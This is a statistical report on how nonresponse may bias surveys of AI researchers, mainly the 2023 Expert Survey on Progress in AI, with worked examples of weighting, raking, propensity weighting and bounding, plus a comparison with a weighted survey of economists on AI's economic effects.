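# Weighting, bounding and sensitivity analysis for nonresponse in surveys of AI experts

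## The survey figures and the missing answers

Surveys of AI experts ask AI researchers when they expect machines to outperform human workers, which harms deserve concern, and how likely AI is to lead to disaster. Most people who receive such a survey do not fill it in. This is called nonresponse, and it can skew the results because the people who don't answer may hold different opinions from those who do. Analysts can deal with it after the survey in several ways. Weighting counts some respondents more heavily, to stand in for similar people who did not answer. Bounding calculates the lowest and highest results that the missing answers could produce. Sensitivity analysis tracks how a result changes with the assumed difference between respondents and nonrespondents.

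The best-documented case is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. About 15% of the researchers it reached in 2023 took part, but people who quote the results often leave this out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a paper about an event at Harvard, compares the audience's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, between 40% and 60%, with a median of 5% "among AI researchers". The 5% is the median of the 2023 respondents. TIME (2024) switched from "researchers" to "respondents" from one sentence to the next. The survey team's own paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), also generalizes from respondents to researchers. It takes the similarity of answers across questions, survey years, regions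 and workplaces as strong support for the claim that "the majority of AI researchers" saw a more than trivial risk of AI causing extinction or something close to it, although those comparisons include only people who answered.

### Who received the 2023 survey, and who answered

AI Impacts set out to survey people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues, a narrower group than "AI researchers" in the everyday sense. Five of the venues are conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR centre on machine learning, while AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly. The sixth is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team collected names from the publications, looked for matching email addresses and wrote to every address it found. The numbers then fell as follows.

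| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Names from the six venues | about 21,800 | |
| Addresses contacted | 20,066 | |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 17.7% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| Answered the question on long-run outcomes | 2,704 | 14.6% |

To raise the response rate, the team offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, announced it in advance and sent at least four reminders. It described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people would have little basis for deciding whether to take part according to their opinions. The response rate is respectable by the usual standards for surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect a rate closer to 10%.

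The team found no address for roughly 1,700 of the names, and 1,607 messages bounced or failed. AI Impacts followed the usual practice of treating these as gaps in coverage and computing the response rate on the 18,459 addresses that worked. An address can work even if its owner no longer reads it, so somewhat fewer people saw and ignored the invitation than the table suggests, though nobody knows how many fewer. From here on, "everyone invited" means these 18,459 people, of whom 15,681 answered no questions.

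### The results at issue

The most quoted figure comes from a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and to say "how positive or negative" they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". Respondents divided 100% among five kinds of outcome, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

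Of the 2,704 people who answered, 38% gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% (the headline share), and 57.8% gave it at least 5%. The median was 5% and the mean 9%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that respondents on average considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, giving 52% to the two good outcomes together and 27% to the two bad ones.

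A median of at least 5% means that at least half of the group gave 5% or more. The missing answers could therefore pull the median below 5% only if they could pull the share who gave 5% or more from 57.8% to below 50%. This is useful because shares are much easier to reason about than medians. The mean can't be checked this way, since it also depends on how high the high answers are.

AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, that asked more directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

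| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In the middle row, extinction from loss of control drew higher numbers than extinction from AI advances of any kind. The former cannot be more likely, because loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so chance could account for some of the difference. Still, rewording the question can move the share by several points, even before accounting for nonresponse.

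Grace and colleagues are also inconsistent about the cutoff. Where they report the 41%, 47% and 51%, they write that these respondents gave a "greater than" 10% chance, but in the abstract, the discussion and a supplementary chart, the threshold is at least 10%. The difference could matter a good deal, because people like round numbers and anyone who answered exactly 10% is counted only under "at least". The median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of respondents had given more than 10%. So "at least" must be correct for that question, and presumably for the other two. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), also uses "at least", and gives the unrounded range across all four questions as 37.8% to 51.4%.

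### Two kinds of missing answer

Unit nonresponse means that an invited person does not take the survey. Item nonresponse means that a person takes it but leaves a particular question unanswered. Critics of ESPAI have sometimes worried about item nonresponse, but it is not a serious problem in this survey.

Only 655 people answered the question about extinction within 100 years, mainly because the software showed it to a random quarter or so of respondents. Because they were chosen at random, the people who saw it fairly represent all respondents. Across the three extinction questions, 2,637 people answered one, or 95% of all who took part. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary opinion question answered it. The long-run outcomes question was required, so the 74 people who didn't answer it must have left the survey at or before that question.

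In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace works through a pessimistic case in which the 5% who left before the end were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of those remaining then skipped the extinction question. The true medians would then be the observed 47.5th percentile for the long-run outcomes question and the observed 45th percentile for the extinction questions, both of which are still 5%.

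That leaves unit nonresponse, which accounts for 15,681 people, compared with 74. The 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing also count as unit nonrespondents, since they gave no opinions.

### What the missing answers do to a percentage

Suppose AI Impacts had invited 100 researchers and 15 had answered. If 6 of those 15 hold some view, the survey's estimate is 40%. If 17 of the 85 who didn't answer (20%) also hold it, the true figure for all 100 is 23%.

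In general, let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents who hold the view, q the share of nonrespondents who hold it, and P the share among everyone invited. Respondents who hold the view make up rp of the invited population, and nonrespondents who hold it make up (1 − r)q. Nobody is in both groups, so

P = rp + (1 − r)q.

With the numbers above, P = 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.06 + 0.17 = 0.23. This is bookkeeping and needs no assumption about why anybody answered. Subtracting P from p gives the error that comes from reporting the respondents' share as though it were everyone's:

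p − P = (1 − r)(p − q).

The error is the product of the nonresponse rate and the difference in opinion between respondents and nonrespondents, so it is large only when both are large. The National Academies conclude that a falling response rate raises the potential for bias but does not mean that there is any. A survey with a 15% response rate can be exactly right if p and q happen to be equal.

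For the headline share, r is 0.15 and p is 0.38 (r is 0.146 if one counts only the people who answered that question, which changes little). So

P = 0.057 + 0.85q.

Respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome make up 5.7% of everyone invited. The share of all invitees who hold that view also depends on q, the proportion of nonrespondents who would have given such an answer, which nobody measured. That share would be 29.5% if q were 28%, and 46.5% if q were 48%.

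### The same error as a covariance

The identity divides people into respondents and nonrespondents, as if that were a fixed trait. A second expression for the error treats answering as a matter of chance. Each invited person i has a response propensity φᵢ, the probability that this person would answer given the invitation, the payment and other circumstances at the time. This expression goes back to the statistician Jelke Bethlehem in 1988, and *Science and survey management*, an article in a Statistics Canada journal, uses it to work out which nonrespondents an interviewer should follow up.

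Let yᵢ be 1 if person i holds the view and 0 otherwise, and let N be the number of people invited. The expected number of respondents is the sum of the φᵢ, which is N times the mean propensity, or Nr. The expected number of respondents who hold the view is the sum of φᵢyᵢ. Dividing the second by the first gives, very nearly, the share the survey will report. Subtract the true share P and what remains is

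bias ≈ (mean of φᵢyᵢ − rP) / r = Cov(φ, y) / r.

The numerator is the covariance of propensity and opinion, which is positive when people who hold the view are more likely to answer. The denominator is the mean response rate. In the example with 100 researchers, the mean of φᵢyᵢ is 0.06 and rP is 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.0345, so the covariance is 0.0255. Dividing by 0.15 gives 0.17, the same 17 points as before, because the covariance formula reduces to (1 − r)(p − q) when every propensity is either 0 or 1.

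This formula shows more clearly than the identity that nonresponse bias can differ between questions in the same survey. The propensities stay the same, but y changes from one question to the next. Researchers' readiness to fill in the survey might be unrelated to when they expect an AI to fold laundry but strongly related to whether they worry about extinction. The same 2,778 people could then represent the field well on the first subject and badly on the second. A given covariance also produces more bias when r is low. A covariance that would cause an error of 2 points at a 75% response rate would cause one of 10 points at 15%.

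### Why thousands of respondents do not help

The size of the sample appears in neither formula. A large sample reduces the error from random variation in who is sampled. If the 2,704 people who answered the long-run question were a random selection from everyone invited, the usual 95% margin of error on the headline share would be about 1.8 percentage points either way. That margin describes how much p would vary if one kept drawing respondents by the same process, but it doesn't account for doubts about the process itself. Grace and colleagues are careful about this in one note, where they explain that their 2023 intervals are narrower than those for 2022 because they are more certain about the average respondent's views.

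In the case where q is 28%, the error is 8.5 points, more than four times the margin. If AI Impacts had invited twice as many authors, with the same response patterns, the margin would have shrunk to 1.3 points but the error would still be 8.5. According to *Unit non-response*, the bias does not disappear as the sample grows. A random sample of about 30 researchers in which everyone answered would typically be off by about as much as this survey of thousands.

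An error of 8.5 points arises if 19% of the people who hold the view answer the survey and 13% of the others do. This would not require unusual behaviour, since most people in both groups would still ignore the survey. ESPAI's growth gives no reason to think such an error is less likely. The number of respondents nearly quadrupled from 2022 to 2023, but the response rate went from 17% to 15%.

### When the gap can be repaired from known traits

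Whether analysts can correct the error depends on its cause. Nonresponse is ignorable when, among people with the same known traits, answering the survey is unrelated to the opinion in question. Suppose that company researchers answer less often than university researchers and hold different views, but that within each group the worried and the unworried answer at the same rate. The raw percentage is then off because it includes too few company researchers, but those who answered are a fair sample of those who did not, so counting each of them more heavily corrects the error. The term "ignorable" is slightly misleading, because the analyst still has to make this correction and can ignore only the question of why particular people answered.

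Nonresponse is nonignorable when the opinion itself, or something tied to it, affects who answers even among people with the same known traits. For example, two researchers may share an employer, age and country, but one worries about AI risk and answers the survey, while the other thinks the subject is silly and deletes the invitation. Weighting on those traits gives them the same weight, so if there are many such pairs, the weighted estimate of concern stays too high. The estimate could instead be too low if people who are worried about AI have grown tired of surveys.

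Respondents' answers cannot show which of these situations holds. Checking directly would require comparing p with q within a group of similar people, and q is missing. The same dataset is compatible with no bias or a great deal of it. When the 2023 results came out, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked the useful question in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about them: "Quantitatively how large do you think the non-response bias might be?"

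### Four positions

There are four broad ways to respond to that, and they differ mainly in how much one is willing to assume about q.

- Correct for known traits. This treats nonresponse as ignorable and reweights the respondents until they resemble the invited population, which *Unit non-response* describes as the traditional approach.
- Assume nothing. This lets q be anything from 0% to 100% and reports the whole range of values that P could then take.
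- Assume selection of limited strength. This allows opinion to affect who answers, but only up to a stated degree, and asks at what degree a published claim would fail; *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* (2024) is a recent example of the statistical machinery for it.
- Collect new evidence. This goes after q itself, for instance by paying some people far more than $50 to take part and seeing whether the answers change, which Grace mentions in the AI Impacts FAQ as something the team could still do.

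The 2023 wave is the natural one to try these methods on, even though AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* now reports the 2024 results. For 2023, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, which can be used to weight the answers. It also published results for separate groups of respondents and released the anonymised answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the same wave, comes with open-source code and the source data, so readers can check its calculations or change its assumptions. However, the answers date from October 2023. Opinions in the field may have changed in the three years since, so the 38% is a poor guide to what AI researchers think now, regardless of nonresponse.

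## Weighting respondents by known traits

We don't know what the 15,681 nonrespondents think about AI and extinction, but much else about them is public. Each published at a leading AI venue in 2022, so with some patience analysts can usually find their workplace, approximate citation count and the year they started a PhD online. These traits are enough to identify which kinds of researcher are underrepresented among respondents and to give their answers more weight.

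The best argument for weighting is that leaving the answers unweighted also involves an assumption. A raw percentage is right only if nonrespondents as a whole hold the same opinions as respondents. For a weighted percentage, that has to be true only among people with the same traits, which is usually easier to believe. Weighting also requires nothing further from the people who ignored the invitation. It can occasionally make an estimate worse. Suppose a survey has too few company researchers, which raises measured concern, and too few worried researchers of every kind, which lowers it by the same amount. The raw figure is then right by luck, and correcting for sector alone would make it too low. Still, an analyst who can see an imbalance has little reason to leave it uncorrected in the hope that something else cancels it.

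### What AI Impacts found when it looked people up

Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents by gender, region, PhD start year, citations, and work in industry or academia. They describe these data as "best guesses from available public data". The largest difference was in sector, as people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The paper gives no ratio for PhD start year.

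The figures for industry and women compare a group's share of respondents with its share of nonrespondents. The figures for citations and Asia compare a group's response rate with that of everyone invited, which is the same as comparing its share of respondents with its share of everyone invited. These are different ratios, because "everyone invited" includes the respondents themselves. Call the respondent-to-nonrespondent ratio a and the base-rate ratio b. If a group makes up some share of the nonrespondents, it makes up a times that share of the respondents, and (1 − r) + ra times that share of everyone invited. So

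b = a / (1 − r + ra).

With r at 15%, the four results look like this on both scales.

| Group | Share of respondents ÷ share of nonrespondents | Group's response rate ÷ overall response rate | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% (reported) | 65% | about 10% |
| Women | 66% (reported) | 70% | about 10% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 65% | 69% (reported) | about 10% |
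| People in Asia | 82% | 84% (reported) | about 13% |

The two scales are close here only because so few people answered. In a survey with a 60% response rate, a respondent-to-nonrespondent ratio of 61% would mean a base-rate ratio of 80%.

AI Impacts has not been consistent about which ratio it means. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues gave all four figures relative to the base rate, and the AI Impacts FAQ still does so for women. The later published paper changed the wording only for industry and women, so the change is presumably a correction. The FAQ also applies the 84% to people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia, whereas the paper's wording is "people in Asia". These could be quite different groups, since many researchers studied in China or India and now work in California.

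The ratios are also imprecise. Women made up around a tenth of the samples. If they were exactly 10% of the nonrespondents, the 66% is based on about 24 women among the 369 respondents, and its 95% interval would run from about 42% to 104%. Women may therefore have responded at the same rate as men. For industry, assuming a 30% share among nonrespondents, the interval would be about 48% to 78%, so the gap is very likely real but could be considerably larger or smaller than reported.

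### Weighting on one trait

The simplest method is post-stratification. The analyst sorts everyone invited into groups and weights the respondents so that each group counts in proportion to its known size. If a group makes up a share S of everyone invited and a share s of respondents, each of its respondents gets the weight

w = S / s.

The weight is 1 divided by the base-rate ratio. Someone who mistook industry's 61% for a base-rate ratio would therefore give industry respondents a weight of 1.64, instead of the correct weight of about 1.54.

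Calculating the weights requires the actual shares, but Grace and colleagues published only the ratios. The calculations from here on use assumed shares, so they are illustrations, not estimates from the survey's data. Suppose 30% of nonrespondents work in industry. Then 0.61 × 30% = 18.3% of respondents do, as do 0.15 × 18.3% + 0.85 × 30% = 28.2% of everyone invited. Each industry respondent gets a weight of 28.2/18.3 = 1.54, and each of the remaining respondents gets 71.8/81.7 = 0.88.

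Suppose that 30% of industry respondents and 40% of the others hold some view. The raw figure is 0.183 × 30% + 0.817 × 40% = 38.2%. The weighted figure is 0.282 × 30% + 0.718 × 40% = 37.2%. Weighting by the trait with the largest imbalance in the survey therefore moves the result by one point when the two groups' opinions differ by 10 points.

The reason is easy to see in general. Let p₁ be the share holding the view among the group's respondents and p₀ the share among all other respondents. The raw estimate is sp₁ + (1 − s)p₀ and the weighted one is Sp₁ + (1 − S)p₀. Subtracting gives

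shift = (S − s)(p₁ − p₀).

Weighting a group to its known share shifts the estimate by the change in the group's share times the difference in opinion between the group and everyone else. For industry, a 9.9-point change in share and a 10-point difference in opinion give a shift of 0.099 × 10 = 0.99 points. If a group's members think like everyone else, weighting makes no difference, even when the group is badly underrepresented.

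On the long-run outcomes question, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia. The medians for good outcomes were slightly higher in industry, at 12.75% against 10% for "extremely good" and 30% against 25% for "on balance good". Equal medians don't prove that the same share of each sector gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome. About a fifth of all respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%, so the shares could still differ considerably. But they would have to differ by 40 percentage points to move the headline share by 4, which would be surprising with medians this similar.

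### Seniority

People often worry that the most accomplished experts are too busy to answer surveys, and the 69% figure is some evidence for this. AI Impacts published the share of respondents, broken down by several measures of seniority, who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

| Respondents | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
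| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Suppose a quarter of invited authors have at least 1,000 citations. If they respond at 69% of the base rate, they make up 17.25% of respondents. Their figure is 59.0% and the overall figure is 57.8%, so the figure for everyone else must be about 57.5%. Weighting raises the highly cited group's share by 7.75 points, to 25%. Multiplying 0.0775 by the gap of roughly 1.5 points gives an increase of about 0.1 points, which moves the overall figure from 57.8% to 57.9%.

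But that 59.0% probably rests on very few people. Grace and colleagues split the citation results for the question about when human-level AI will arrive into groups of 53, 56, 63 and 57 people, a total of 229, although 1,714 people answered the question. AI Impacts seems to have had citation counts only for the 369 respondents it looked up, because about 62% of all respondents answered the question, and 62% of 369 is about 228. If the same is true of the seniority table, and 17.25% of those 369 people had at least 1,000 citations, then the 59.0% comes from roughly 60 people and has a margin of error of about 12 points.

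This uncertainty has little effect on the weighted total, because the calculation multiplies the uncertain opinion gap by a small change in share. The total would fall by 1.0 point if the true figure for highly cited respondents were 47%, and rise by 1.2 points if it were 71%. Even if no highly cited respondent had given 5% or more, the weighted total would still be a majority, at 52.4%, as long as highly cited researchers make up about a quarter of the field, as assumed.

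Years in the current field deserves the most attention, because concern falls steadily with it, to below half among people with at least 20 years, and no response ratio has been published for it. If, as a guess, people with that much experience make up 10% of everyone invited and also respond at 69% of the base rate, weighting them up would lower the 57.8% by about 0.3 points. The shift is again small, mostly because the group is small. A large shift would require many more nonrespondents with long experience, which seems unlikely at venues where the median respondent had worked in their area for five years.

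### Gender

Grace and colleagues found that women generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. If women are 10% of nonrespondents, they are 6.6% of respondents and 9.5% of everyone invited, so weighting by gender would raise their share by 2.9 points. Even if women were 20 points less likely than men to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, the headline share would drop by only about 0.6 points. Grace and colleagues also note that the small number of women limits how much this imbalance could matter.

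### Region, timelines and risk

Region is the only trait for which the survey found both a measurable response gap and a large difference of opinion. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. They were 624 of the 1,609 people in the regional breakdown of that question, or 38.8%. If they responded at 84% of the base rate, as the FAQ reports, then 38.8/0.84 = 46.2% of everyone invited studied in Asia. Weighting would raise their share by 7.4 points, which would move the date by which respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of such machines about 0.8 years earlier (0.074 × 11), from 2047 to about 2046.

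This is an approximation. AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and takes the year in which the average crosses 50% as its forecast. Weighting would change how much each person's curve counts in the average, but the crossing point wouldn't necessarily move in proportion to the group's share. For a shift this small, the error should be minor.

The shift from weighting by region is also small, about a twentieth of the effect of changing the question's format. The estimated time to a 50% chance was 17 years when respondents had to name years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years when they had to name probabilities for fixed years.

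In the FAQ, Grace concludes from the regional results that an unbiased survey would find AI "to be sooner and more risky". If so, nonresponse would be making the results understate concern, whereas critics suspect it inflates concern. The "sooner" part holds up, as far as region goes, but the "more risky" part depends on the question. On the extinction questions, the median among people who studied in Asia was 10%, against 5% for North America and for Europe, so giving them more weight would raise the numbers. On the long-run outcomes question, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region. People who studied in Asia were, if anything, more optimistic on this question than those who studied in North America, with higher medians for both good outcomes (15% against 10%, and 30% against 25%) and a lower one for "on balance bad" (10% against 15%). Weighting by region could therefore make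 the extinction answers more pessimistic and the long-run answers more optimistic. It also corrects only for region, which is not enough to make a survey unbiased.

### Raking: several traits at once

Correcting an imbalance in one trait can worsen an imbalance in another. Post-stratification can handle this by making a separate group for every combination of traits, such as industry researchers in Asia, but then the analyst has to know how many people in the population have each combination. Often only the totals for each trait are available, and raking can work with those. The analyst scales the weights to match the totals for one trait, does the same for each of the other traits, and repeats the cycle until the weighted sample matches all the totals.

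In an invented survey of 1,000 respondents, 200 work in industry and 380 are in Asia. In the population, 30% work in industry and 45% are in Asia, so the weighted counts should be 300 and 450.

| Step | Academia, Asia | Academia, elsewhere | Industry, Asia | Industry, elsewhere | Industry total | Asia total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 320 | 480 | 60 | 140 | 200 | 380 |
| Cycle 1, match sector | 280 | 420 | 90 | 210 | 300 | 370 |
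| Cycle 1, match region | 340.5 | 366.7 | 109.5 | 183.3 | 292.8 | 450 |
| Cycle 2, match sector | 337.1 | 362.9 | 112.2 | 187.8 | 300 | 449.2 |
| Cycle 2, match region | 337.7 | 362.4 | 112.3 | 187.6 | 299.9 | 450 |

In the first cycle, the analyst matches sector by multiplying the academic cells by 700/800 and the industry cells by 300/200. This corrects the industry total but lowers the Asian total from 380 to 370, further from its target. The analyst then matches region by multiplying the Asian cells by 450/370 and the rest by 550/630, which moves the industry total slightly off target again. After the second cycle, the industry total is off by less than a tenth of a person. Dividing the final counts by the starting ones gives weights of about 1.06 for academics in Asia, 0.76 for academics elsewhere, 1.87 for industry researchers in Asia and 1.34 for industry researchers elsewhere.

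Suppose the shares of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome in those four cells are 42%, 36%, 40% and 34%. The raw result is 37.9% and the raked one is 38.1%. Weighting up industry lowers the result and weighting up Asia raises it, so the two effects mostly cancel. Such cancellation isn't guaranteed, but it is a common reason why the total correction is smaller than one would guess from the individual ratios.

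Raking matches the known totals for region and sector, but it takes the association between them, which the analyst doesn't know, from the respondents. In the table above, the odds of being in Asia are 1.56 times as high for academics as for industry researchers, both before and after raking. If the nonrespondents include many more engineers at Chinese companies than that association implies, the weighted cell counts will be wrong even though the totals are right.

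### Inverse-propensity weighting

The third method works directly with the response propensities φᵢ, each person's probability of answering. The analyst estimates them from known traits and gives each respondent the weight 1/φ̂ᵢ, where the hat marks an estimate. A respondent with an estimated propensity of 10% stands for ten invited people: themselves and nine who stayed silent. The weighted share is

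Σ(yᵢ/φ̂ᵢ) / Σ(1/φ̂ᵢ),

with both sums running over respondents only.

With sector as the only trait, this gives the same answer as post-stratification. On the assumptions used above, industry researchers responded at 9.7% and everyone else at 17.1%. The weights are 10.3 and 5.9, which have the same proportion to each other as 1.54 and 0.88. (Everyone else was thus about 1.8 times as likely to answer as industry researchers. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano put the largest differences of this sort at about 1.5 times.)

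The method becomes more useful when there are many traits, or traits that come as numbers. The usual tool is logistic regression, which models the log odds of answering as a sum of terms:

log(φ / (1 − φ)) = β₀ + β₁(industry) + β₂(log citations) + β₃(PhD start year) + …

The analyst doesn't have to divide citation counts into bands, as post-stratification would require, but does have to assume the model has the right shape. For example, a single linear term for PhD start year will miss a pattern in which response rates are high for junior and very senior people and low for those in between.

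Applying this to the 2023 samples takes an extra step because AI Impacts looked up a larger share of respondents (369 of 2,778) than of nonrespondents (589 of 15,681). As a result, 39% of the pooled sample had answered, compared with 15% of the people invited. To correct for this, each sampled respondent should count as about 7.5 people and each sampled nonrespondent as about 27. Skipping this step would make the estimated propensities much too high and the weights too similar.

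### Small cells and lost precision

Weighting on every combination of the available traits would divide the respondents too finely. Two genders, four regions, two sectors, three bands of citations and three of PhD start year make 144 combinations. The 369 sampled respondents would average fewer than three per combination, and in practice many combinations would have none. Weighting cannot correct for an empty combination, because there is nobody in it to count more heavily.

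A nearly empty cell is almost as awkward as an empty one. Suppose the samples contain one respondent and five nonrespondents who are highly cited women in Asian companies. That respondent is 0.27% of the respondent sample, but her group makes up about 0.76% of everyone invited, so her answers get a weight of 2.8. The usual remedies are merging similar cells, capping large weights or raking on the totals only. All of them accept a little imbalance to avoid relying too heavily on a few people's answers.

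The statistician Leslie Kish's formula puts a number on the cost of unequal weights. If respondent i has weight wᵢ, the weighted survey is about as precise as an unweighted one with

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

respondents. When all weights are equal, this is just the number of respondents. In the raking example the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,092, so the effective sample is 1,000²/1,092, or about 916. Applied to the 2,704 people who answered the long-run outcomes question, the same weights would leave about 2,480 effective respondents and widen the margin of error from 1.8 points to 1.9. That is a trivial price. More extreme weights get expensive quickly, though. If a tenth of the respondents had a weight of 5 and the rest shared what was left, 1,000 people would give only as much precision as 360.

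Kish's formula leaves out error in the targets, which are also estimates. If 30% of the 589 sampled nonrespondents work in industry, the margin of error on that share is about 3.7 points. With a 10-point gap in opinion between sectors, this adds about 0.3 points of uncertainty to the weighted result.

### What weighting assumes

All three methods assume that nonresponse is ignorable once the chosen traits are taken into account, and that everyone had some chance of answering. If a certain kind of researcher never opens survey invitations, no respondents can be weighted to represent them.

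The identity p − P = (1 − r)(p − q) from the start of the report carries over to each group. If group g has response rate r_g, and its respondents and nonrespondents hold the view at rates p_g and q_g, the error that remains after weighting is

Σ S_g (1 − r_g)(p_g − q_g).

Suppose that in both industry and academia, nonrespondents are 10 points less likely than respondents to hold the view. This leaves an error of 8.5 points that weighting by sector doesn't reduce. By comparison, the corrections above for industry, gender and citations were each about a point or less. A small correction from weighting therefore suggests that the traits used in the weights introduced little bias, but the correction would be just as small if worried people in every group had been more likely to respond.

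### The missing weighted estimate

When the 2023 results came out, Joshua Blake praised the survey in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* but wanted to see "an attempt to correct for response bias (eg weighting)". Blake guessed from the appendix on participation that weights would widen the distributions, because women were more uncertain and less likely to respond, but would otherwise change little.

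The first half of that guess looks right. On the assumptions used above, weighting would raise the share of industry researchers by 9.9 points, women by 2.9, highly cited authors by 7.8 and people who studied in Asia by 7.4. If the four effects are simply added, each group would have to be about 28 points less likely than everyone else to give an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance before the 57.8% fell below half. The published gaps for these groups are far smaller, and the gap for highly cited authors has the opposite sign. The second half is more doubtful, because the paper reports that women expected less extreme outcomes, so giving them more weight should slightly reduce the average probability of both extremes.

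Grace and colleagues published no weighted results, and the main reanalysis of the data, Tom Adamczewski's report for AI Impacts, addressed other problems. It considers four changes: showing the range of responses, combining the two questions about human-level AI, taking medians across respondents instead of means, and fitting more flexible curves. The code is open, so much of the work for a weighted version is already done. Outsiders lack the number of people in each group in the two lookup samples, preferably broken down by combinations of traits. AI Impacts could publish those counts without revealing anyone's answers, and real figures could then replace the assumed 25% and 30%.

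## What other expert surveys did about weighting

Most surveys of AI experts, including those by AI Impacts, report unweighted answers, sometimes after checking how respondents differ from people who didn't respond. The clearest exception is the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts. It weighted the answers of a panel of economists and published both the weighted and unweighted results. In one case, weighting changed the estimate by much more than the one-point corrections calculated for ESPAI.

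### Weighting 69 economists

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, invited 4,866 experts (economists, AI company employees and AI policy researchers). The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Only 147 experts, or 3% of those invited, completed it, including 69 economists who met the study's criteria.

An AI agent and human assistants then searched the web for public information about the economists who took part and those who didn't. The two groups were quite different.

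| Trait | Participants | Everyone in the sampling frame | Used for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years of experience | 26% | 57% | Yes |
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% | Yes |
| Based in Europe | 60% | 41% | Yes |
| At least 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% | No |
| On a list of well-known economists | 3% | 11% | No |
| Women | 17% | 21% | No |

Karger and colleagues had too few people to weight on every trait. They dropped traits that overlapped with others, favoured those with the largest gaps, and chose experience (in three bands) and continent (North America, Europe and elsewhere). They raked the sample to the frame's totals for these two traits. The largest weight was 12.9 times the smallest. If the published weights add up to 1, as they appear to, the most heavily weighted economist had 6% of the group's total weight, about four times an equal share.

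This makes the estimates less precise. By Kish's formula, any weights that raise the most experienced economists from 26% to 57% of the total reduce the 69 people to an effective sample of at most 46. Weighting by continent as well probably lowers it to around 40.

The economists forecast annual GDP growth and labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. They gave one forecast taking everything into account and another assuming a "rapid" scenario, in which AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

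| Economists' median forecast | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, 2030, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050, rapid scenario | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| Participation, 2050 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Participation, 2030, rapid scenario | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Participation, 2050, rapid scenario | 58.0% | 55.0% |

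(The charts in the same appendix differ from its text by 0.1 or 0.2 points for two of the participation figures.)

Weighting made the economists' forecasts more conservative about growth but less conservative about jobs, so it did not consistently tone them down. The last row matters most, because weighting affects whether economists look unusually sceptical about AI and jobs. Participation was 62.6% in 2025. In the rapid scenario, the unweighted economists expected it to fall 4.6 points to 58.0% by 2050, close to the general public's forecast of 57.7%. The weighted economists expected it to fall 7.6 points to 55.0%, close to the forecasts of the AI experts (54%) and of a group of people with a record of accurate forecasts (54.6%).

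Karger and colleagues are inconsistent about how much this matters. Where they describe recruitment, they call the effect on their results "minimal", but a few pages later they call the effect on participation "moderate-to-large". They find it reassuring that even the larger changes fall well within the range between the forecasters' 10th and 90th percentiles. This seems like the wrong comparison. The range shows how unsure the typical economist is about the economy in 2050, whereas the weights are meant to correct an estimate of what the typical economist thinks. That estimate could be three points off no matter how unsure the economists are.

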